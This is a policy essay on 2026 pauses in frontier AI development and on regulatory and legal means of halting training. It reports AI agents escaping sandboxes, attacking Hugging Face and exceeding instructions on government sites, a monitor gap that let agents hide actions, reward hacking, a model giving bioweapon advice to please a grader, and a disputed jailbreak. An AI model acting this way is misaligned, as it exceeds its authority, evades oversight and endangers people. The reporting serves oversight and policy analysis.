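To judge whether tests come early enough, developers would have to record when they first saw signs of a dangerous ability, when someone acted on them, and when the model first had the opportunity to do harm. That opportunity often comes when internal testing starts. In the Hugging Face case, the first sign came about six weeks before the break-in, which would have been enough time to stop an evaluation but not to prepare safeguards that take six months.

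The arithmetic of ten failed attacks also applies to the tests. If testers found the hidden skill in all of 30 blind trials, their true miss rate could still be almost 10%. They would need about 300 trials without a miss to show that the rate was below 1%, and that result would cover only the kinds of skill that someone had thought to hide.

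## What developers stopped in 2026, and why

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their own work several times, and the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model three days after its release. The argument about whether a pause is practical therefore no longer has to rely on hypothetical cases. The main halts, in order, were:

| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | Condition for resuming |
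|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Government order after a report of a jailbreak | All customer access | Other Claude models | About two and a half weeks | Government approval |
| OpenAI, July and August | Hugging Face break-in; signs that Astra might be at the Critical level | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment; the largest planned run; some uses of Astra | Smaller runs, other research, products | Two weeks; largest run until 28 August | Better isolation and monitoring, more evidence of alignment |
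| Anthropic, August | Models' unauthorized actions on real systems during tests | External cybersecurity evaluations; higher-risk training environments | Other training, products | Several weeks, longer for some environments | Automatic blocking of escapes, alerts to staff, rules for outside testers |
| OpenAI, September | A research model's access to the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Products | 11 days | Repairs, no internet access |
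| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in internal tests | Public release | Work on a later version | No release; GPT-6.2 in November | None known |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining of the next flagship model | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks | Anthropic's own satisfaction with its progress |

Only the last of these was purely a precaution. The others followed discoveries, which ranged from a break-in at another company to a disputed report of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards.

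### Halts that followed a discovery

Right after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in the riskiest settings, those in its research clusters where models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then reviewed these workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. During the two-week halt to reinforcement learning, it strengthened its training environments and extended its monitoring.

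The August finding about Astra was a separate trigger, since Astra had taken no part in the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of hacking concerns. OpenAI acted on a test result before releasing Astra, whereas the break-in had already harmed another company.

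OpenAI's halt may have been less voluntary than it looked. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts thought the models behind the break-in may have entered a risk category in which OpenAI's own policy was supposed to require a temporary pause in development.

Before resuming, OpenAI required stronger isolation and a new monitoring system. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The new rule removes the choice to continue after an alert, which staff had wrongly done during the July evaluation.

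The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for the hack investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI has not published a total, but it says the new security standards came at "great cost" and delayed frontier research.

These measures did not prevent another escape. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI halted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) linked the pause to OpenAI's disclosure, hours earlier on 25 September, that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. In one case they had posted public information from the Securities and Exchange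 Commission elsewhere on the internet.

OpenAI later attributed the pause to the configuration error. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The pause therefore began on 20 September, five days before the disclosure, which supports OpenAI's account.

OpenAI had promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. To test them, it had teams of its own agents try to break out. Some escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet by using previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings. OpenAI fixed these and barred internet access. It says the agents found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

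OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training about three weeks earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

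OpenAI also held back a finished model during the September pause. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. Evidently, a version that behaves well does not guarantee that the next one will. OpenAI kept developing the series and announced GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after the report.

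Anthropic's halts in August also came after models had reached real systems. On 30 July the company reported three incidents in which models got onto the internet through another organization's misconfigured test environment. On 4 August AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorized actions on the internet, which AISI had deliberately let it access.

According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic suspended external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly suspended its own. It resumed them with software that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to check the isolation before every evaluation, tell the model what was off limits, and monitor it in real time.

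Anthropic also suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments remained suspended pending a manual review or better detection software. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes this halt as more important than the halt to evaluations and plausibly much more expensive, though apparently smaller than OpenAI's.

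### The withdrawal of Fable 5

The government stopped Fable 5 after its release. Late on 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to block access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff. Mitchell (2026) explains in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

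According to the risk-analysis company RANE (2026), the order reportedly came after Amazon told the government about a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5 in a way that threatened national security. Anthropic disputed the danger. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak essentially meant asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find.

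Anthropic complained that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt all new releases of frontier models. It has an obvious interest in saying so. But the government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the discovery justified the halt.

By 1 July Anthropic had restored access to Fable 5 worldwide. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company in the meantime to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Some American organizations had regained access to Mythos 5 earlier.

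This is the only halt that a government ordered, and it took effect within hours. Although the order targeted foreigners, Americans lost access too. It concerned access to two finished models and did not stop Anthropic from training others.

### A delay without an incident

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next flagship model from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying that no safety incident caused the delay. Anthropic had not yet reached the higher standard of alignment and security it wanted for the next generation of models, and it will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

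The company is using the time to move technical staff to safety and related work. Mynavi News (2026) reports that it has transferred dozens, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, and is transferring more than 100 others. The company now requires its most sensitive models to be trained and run on tightly restricted computing clusters, and is reviewing its pretraining data and reinforcement learning environments.

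According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic disclosed in its IPO prospectus in late October that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month to strengthen protection against theft of the model's weights. Some critics suspect that the company simply missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint, but it gave this security reason a month before Amodei's essay, which is some evidence against that. The prospectus apparently did not describe the delay as a way to pace AI development, so the critics may be right that this purpose came later.

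Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race, although the AI Futures Project's model suggests that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Both can be right, because a delay can do a company substantial commercial harm without giving society much more time.

### What the halts targeted

Several of these were targeted pauses, in which a developer stopped one kind of work and continued the rest. In the clearest examples, OpenAI stopped runs that could execute code or reach the internet, and Anthropic suspended higher-risk training environments. Anthropic also stopped cybersecurity evaluations, which was equally specific but applied to testing rather than development. The withdrawal of Fable 5 and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra each applied to a particular model, at or after release.

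OpenAI's September pause covered its most capable models regardless of subject, so it was closer to a general pause inside one company. The delay of Anthropic's pretraining was not aimed at a particular ability either.

In each halt, the company restricted the conditions under which a model could train or act, then let the work resume once those conditions were safer. None of the halts was meant to keep a model from learning to hack. A regulator could write restrictions like these before training, without predicting how good the model would become at hacking. For example, it could forbid any run in which a model can execute code outside an approved sandbox.

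Anthropic's research suggests training that rewards cheating as another possible target. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or could exploit to earn rewards without doing the task. In cybersecurity simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It behaved worse in these simulations than the same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models. To satisfy a grader, it would also give advice on building biological weapons.

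Anthropic had acted on such signs twice before the summer. In February it noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty. It discarded three days of reinforcement learning, changed the environments and restarted from an earlier saved version. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as cheating or broken tasks, and restored them only after repairing them.

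The February case is an exception to the claim that developers learn what a model does only after training it. Anthropic saw the problem during the run and could still undo it, though this meant losing three days' work. But the problem was how the model behaved, and the company did not try to remove any of the model's abilities.

A ban on training that rewards cheating would also be hard to apply perfectly. Anthropic found that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for too long. Anthropic does not think cheating in training is the only cause of bad behavior. The experiment concentrated on flawed environments, so it does not show how much harm a few of them would do in an ordinary training run.

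### What competitors did in the meantime

No competitor had to stop when OpenAI or Anthropic did. A few days before OpenAI announced its August halt, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that the two companies might now release models on different timetables as both prepared to go public. Anthropic did suspend some training environments that summer, but it chose its own limits and decided for itself to resume.

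Developers kept releasing models during the halts, even their own. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the month it had originally planned to start pretraining its next flagship. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told CNBC.

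Google released models throughout the autumn. Freedom Bunker, a second-hand source, counts four Gemini 4 frontier models released between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. In China, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, which came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on another index.

These dates show that the halts did not bind competitors, but not that Google sped up to take advantage. Google must have begun developing the models well before it released them, and might have kept the same timetable if nobody had stopped.

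The halts were also too short to test how far a company would let itself fall behind competitors. Neither company stopped making progress entirely. If OpenAI had done so for 11 days, a competitor would have gained about 6% on it, assuming that the length of task models can complete doubles every four months. Six weeks without progress would have given the competitor about 27%.

Anthropic's voluntary waiting period is 14 days, far shorter than the one Amodei wants in law. Häggström criticizes him for not offering the longer wait without guarantees from competitors. Häggström supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), which would have a company stop even if no others follow. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. No halt in 2026 tested that promise, because Anthropic still believes AI can be built safely.

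### Two readings of the same halts

The halts can be read as showing that a targeted pause is practical. Developers identified particular runs, environments and models, stopped them, fixed the problems and restarted, and most customers noticed little. Forkast describes OpenAI's August halt as an operational decision, not a rhetorical gesture. A company that can stop its largest reinforcement learning run for weeks can hardly tell a regulator that such a stop is technically impossible.

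On this reading, the developers did not need foresight either. OpenAI did not know beforehand exactly how dangerous Astra would be, but a few days of testing gave it enough reason to stop some of the work. GPT-6.1 Astra likewise failed its tests before release. In both cases the company acted on what it had found without waiting for outsiders to be harmed.

The halts can also be read as confirming the argument, because developers chose what to stop only after something had surprised them. In its later assessment of the summer incidents, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". OpenAI strengthened its isolation in August but had to stop again in September because of a mistake it had missed. A regulator trying in January to list the dangerous lines of work would probably have missed some of these problems too.

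Supporters of this reading can add that none of the halts removed the dangerous ability. OpenAI released Astra with its hacking skill intact, although it limited who could use the most advanced part. All of these halts came too late for anyone who wanted a pause to keep that skill from existing.

The first reading is right that developers can stop part of their work. After 2026 it is hard to argue that a partial stop has to end all research, or that a company cannot resume after one. The second reading is right that no developer identified a dangerous ability in advance and prevented it. Nobody tried, so the year's events cannot show whether such an attempt would have worked. They support conditional pauses, and rules about the conditions in which models are trained, more than a ban on developing a particular ability.

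Even that support depends on what a developer must do before it resumes. OpenAI could restart after 11 days because it mainly had to repair software and cut off internet access, and its agents could test the repairs by attacking them. The halt might have lasted far longer if OpenAI had needed strong evidence that its models would never misuse such gaps, because nobody yet has a reliable test for that.

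## What regulators can order

Public authorities can stop some things without knowing beforehand what a model will do. Their clearest powers cover a model's release, and stopping a training run is much harder. OpenAI, for example, decided for itself when to end its September pause. Florida's attorney general asked a court on 28 September to forbid the company to develop new models without outside approval, but OpenAI resumed training three days later, and the court had still not ruled by mid-November.

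### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those that could do large-scale harm across the Union. *Article 51* presumes that a model has the "high impact capabilities" that put it in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models below the threshold, since computing power is a rough guide to danger. It can change the threshold as chips and methods improve.

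A company knows early whether it will cross that line. The explanatory text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* notes that training takes considerable planning and that developers allocate the computing power in advance. *Article 52*, also from the European Commission, therefore requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. In the earlier example, where 100,000 chips perform 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, the run passes 10²⁵ on its third day, and the company could work this out before it started. The company can argue that its model does not belong in the group, but the duty to notify applies without anyone having to forecast what the model will be able to do.

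Companies must then assess and reduce the systemic risks of their models. They have had this duty since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can demand information and access to a model, require a company to reduce risks, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, that would be more than €9 billion, as Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

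*Article 92*, on the European Commission's site, lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the evaluators' access can include the model's weights, the computers that run it, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company stop logging what the evaluators do, which should make it harder to prepare a model for the test.

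If the Commission objects to what it finds, it can ask the company to restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it under *Article 93*, in the same European Commission edition. The Commission can require a company to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". For withdrawal, the measure need only be necessary and appropriate.

The July regulation also lets the Commission act faster in urgent cases. It can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding that the company broke the Act, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient before the company has answered it. A dangerous ability is not an infringement in itself, so the Commission would have to identify a failure such as a careless risk assessment.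 If a company tested a model thoroughly and still missed the ability, the Commission might not be able to use this power, although it could carry out its own evaluation and use Article 93.

None of these provisions expressly allows the Commission to stop a training run. The definition of a general-purpose model, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces under *Article 51*, excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. The research prototype behind much of the attack on Hugging Face seems to fall outside this definition. The rules also apply only to companies that offer a model in the EU, wherever they have their headquarters, according to a European Commission question-and-answer page. The Commission can threaten to keep a company's next model out of Europe, which might persuade the company to halt training, but only if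 it wants European customers.

The Commission's powers took effect five days before OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. If OpenAI had gone straight to a release, the Commission could have demanded access to the model and, if it found signs of an infringement, kept Astra off the European market while experts tested it. OpenAI chose to halt reinforcement learning, but the Commission had no clear power to order that.

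The Commission may also be slow to use its powers. It calls technical talks with companies its preferred first tool, and intended to continue them after August. Christoph describes the unit responsible for the riskiest models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. He mentions a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The closest precedent he gives is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened a case against X within months of that law taking effect for such platforms, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

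### American laws and the President

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a higher computing threshold than the EU. Its strictest requirements apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new frontier model before releasing it, and send summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in internal use to the state. They must also tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident puts lives in imminent danger.

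Under California's SB 53, a company does not need the state's permission to train, use or release a model. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. A published promise to pause at some threshold therefore has a little legal force, but the company can revise the framework to remove the promise.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also sets safety and transparency requirements for the most advanced models. Like SB 53, it applies to large developers and does not require them to get a license before training. The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that broke its promise to follow it would not be breaking the law.

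President Trump opposes broad limits on AI. In an executive order of December 2025, quoted in Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, he wrote that AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" and directed his administration to work with Congress on a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of 50 state ones. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress could override state laws by passing such a standard.

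On 30 November, four weeks after the midterm elections, Amodei was still proposing a federal power to block dangerous models. A bill granting that power would need the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, and the newly elected Congress does not sit until January. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* attributes the administration's reluctance to a fear of losing ground to China.

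In June, the same administration nevertheless forced Claude Fable 5 off the market within hours. It has resisted general rules about when the government may stop a model, but has kept the option to stop one when it sees a reason. Developers may find this harder to plan around than a strict law.

### Lawsuits that ask for a halt

States and private groups have meanwhile gone to court under older laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, which apply to any industry. A public nuisance is conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. These laws contain no computing threshold or list of dangerous abilities. A judge who finds a violation can order a company to change what it does, and the plaintiffs in 2026 asked for very different changes:

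| Who sued | When | What they want a court to order |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | June, with a motion in September | No new OpenAI models without independent safeguards and approval |
| Eight states | October | No self-improving OpenAI models unless the company can ensure they share human values |
| Four nonprofits | 12 November | No further development of the most advanced models by five companies |
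| California | 16 November | Changes to the way OpenAI develops and tests models |

California's case is the narrowest. Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He argues that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, not that anyone predicted which flaw the agents would exploit. If the court accepts this argument, a developer could be responsible for the conditions of a test even when it did not foresee the result.

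IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California wants a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, for instance by the number of people misled by a false statement. California also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices. The order to change its practices would probably affect future models most.

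The Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund, all nonprofits, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, seeking something close to a general pause. According to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*, the order would cover new models but not existing chatbots. To support their case, the nonprofits allege that the defendants know of "no reliable method" to control their systems, CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports. They also cite executives' warnings, including Amodei's suggestion in 2025 that there was a 25% chance AI would turn out disastrously.

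This lawsuit uses the argument against targeted pauses to seek a broad one. I expect the breadth to hurt the plaintiffs, since a judge would have to stop five companies over harm that has mostly not happened yet. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law also generally have to show that they themselves lost money or property.

Florida's motion falls between the two. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) quotes the motion's claim that OpenAI admits to providing a service "without fully knowing how it works". Much of the other evidence also comes from OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* gives examples such as Altman's statement to the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" without "an extremely strong case" that people can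 keep control of them. In Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*, Attorney General James Uthmeier calls the requested order a rare injunction that the defendants have publicly endorsed.

That goes too far, because Altman supported limits on the whole industry, and OpenAI answered the motion by asking for policies that cover more than one company. A Florida order might also do little outside Florida, because the law behind the request provides for injunctions that are "effective throughout the state" and OpenAI is based in San Francisco. The California cases do not have this weakness with respect to OpenAI.

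OpenAI may also argue that courts should not make such decisions. In Today Headline's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a Hawaii resident describes suing to keep ChatGPT out of his state until OpenAI could demonstrate its safety. By his account, which is the only one given here, the company called AI regulation a "political question" for Congress and the president. If courts agree with OpenAI and Congress does nothing, only the companies would make these decisions in the United States.

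### A training run on day 30

Suppose Congress gave an agency the power to halt training that presents an unacceptable risk, as Amodei proposes. A company begins the 90-day run described above. On day 30 it tests a saved version of the model, which fails in all ten attempts to break into a well-defended network. A copy with some extra training on hacking succeeds twice. The agency's experts think there is a 10% chance that the finished model will be able to break in reliably. Nothing has gone wrong yet, and the experts may be mistaken.

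Almost all the evidence belongs to the company, so the agency would need access to the saved versions of the model, the test results, the plan for the remaining 60 days and any forecasts that staff made before the run. The EU's access rules would be a reasonable starting point, although they would have to cover models still in training. If the agency waited for the company to volunteer evidence, the company would have a reason not to look for any. The same problem affects California's lawsuit, which uses incidents that OpenAI reported itself, and Florida's, which uses public warnings from OpenAI's executives. The obvious remedy is to require reports and punish concealment much more heavily than an honest report of bad news.

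How strong the evidence has to be will often decide the outcome:

| Standard | What someone has to show | Likely result on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | The agency shows that the finished model will probably have the ability | The run continues |
| Prima facie case | The agency shows enough to justify a halt if the company had no answer | Possibly a short halt |
| Ruling out the danger | The company shows that the finished model will not have the ability | The run stops |

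Lawsuits about past harm commonly use a standard of "more likely than not", but it suits this decision badly. Suppose that a successful attack with the finished model would do $10 billion of damage, and that a halt would cost $500 million and certainly prevent it. The halt is worthwhile if the chance of the attack is above $500 million ÷ $10 billion, or 5%. If the halt had only a 50% chance of preventing the attack, the threshold would be 10%. Both thresholds are far below 50%. The chance of an attack is also lower than the agency's 10%, which is only the chance that the model will have the ability. Someone would still have to misuse the model or lose control of it.

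The standard can also be too low. If the company has to rule out every danger an official can imagine, it may never finish a run. A legislature could limit this risk by naming the dangers in the law and stating how much testing is enough.

Under present law, a judge would probably start from the ordinary rules for temporary injunctions, which a Florida court set out in an unrelated case, *Floridians Protecting Freedom v. Agency for Health Care Administration* (2024). The plaintiff must show that it is likely to win the case, that irreparable harm is likely without the order, that no other legal remedy would be adequate, and that the order serves the public interest. It must prove all four with "competent, substantial evidence". The 10% estimate would probably not be enough to show that harm is likely. A statute could help by making the order depend on whether the company had met a testing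 requirement, which the agency can prove on day 30, instead of on what the model will eventually do.

Going to court also takes time. Florida sued in June. OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back in September, as Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. Florida's motion had been pending for 45 days when the nonprofits filed their suit. If the agency in the example had to ask a court on day 30 and waited 45 days, it would get its answer on day 75, when the company had finished five-sixths of the training.

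The agency could act first and let the company appeal afterwards, which would shift the cost of waiting to the company. At a hypothetical $2 an hour for each chip, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day, so a 45-day wait would cost $216 million, not counting lost sales. The EU gives companies at least 21 days to reply to preliminary findings that may lead to a fine, and leaving the chips idle for 21 days would cost about $101 million. The company could reduce these costs by using the chips to serve customers.

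A judge would also have to deal with the free-speech challenge that Villasenor expected, and with the agency's authority under the statute. On the facts of this run, I think a careful judge would want to ask:

- Does the evidence concern this model, or is it an executive's opinion about AI in general?
- What will the company learn, or be unable to undo, if it trains for another two weeks?
- Would a narrower order do, such as stronger protection for the weights and no internet access?
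- What result would allow the company to resume, and who would check it?
- Is a competitor doing the same thing without an order against it?

The question about a narrower order is probably the hardest for the agency. A model in pretraining does not act on real systems, so the main danger on day 30 is that someone steals the weights. The judge might let the run continue to day 45 under tighter security, with an automatic stop if the next test goes badly. That order would be sensible in most cases, but it would be a mistake if the ability emerged abruptly in those two weeks and the weights were poorly protected, which nobody can rule out.

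### Who watches the regulator

If officials can stop a company on suspicion, they can also stop it for a bad reason. The unexplained Fable 5 order is the best evidence for this worry, because outsiders cannot rule out that it was a favor to a competitor. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson makes a related complaint that California's lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

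Regulators are more likely to make arbitrary decisions when nobody can foresee a model's abilities. If a regulator has to prove only that a model *might* be dangerous, it can say so about almost any frontier model and choose which one to target for other reasons. State attorneys general are politicians, and some will want to take on a famous company.

A regulator can also become too friendly with the industry it oversees. California is home to much of the AI industry, and the Los Angeles Times reports that AI companies there attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The money helped to turn a state budget deficit into a surplus, which gives the state a reason to regulate the industry lightly. Private inspectors could also be too lenient. California's SB 813, as its sponsor introduced it in 2025, would have let approved private bodies certify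 developers and given certified developers a defense against some lawsuits. If developers can choose among certifiers, a strict one may lose customers.

The usual reply is that procedure can control discretion. The EU's July regulation requires outside experts to declare their interests, and the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies in at least the previous 12 months. The company concerned can object to an expert and see the non-confidential parts of the documents behind the preliminary findings against it. Computing thresholds also limit discretion, because they apply to every company that crosses them. If no regulator has the power to stop a training run, the discretion belongs to the company, which has more money at stake than any official.

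I find this reply convincing about arbitrary decisions but less convincing about capture. A court can throw out an order that comes without reasons, but it has more trouble with an agency that never issues an order. Few people outside the companies can evaluate a frontier model, and many of those who can have worked for one of the companies or hope to. A 12-month rule reduces this conflict of interest but also shrinks a pool of evaluators that Christoph already considers thin. Public reporting of test results would help more, because other researchers could then see that an agency had ignored a bad result.

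Procedure also takes too long for an emergency. One compromise would be an order that takes effect at once on a prima facie case and expires after 14 days unless the agency shows its evidence to a judge and independent experts. In the example, a mistaken order would cost the company about $67 million in idle chips. The government could compensate the company for that loss, which would discourage officials from halting a run for political reasons but might also make them hesitate when their suspicion was well founded.
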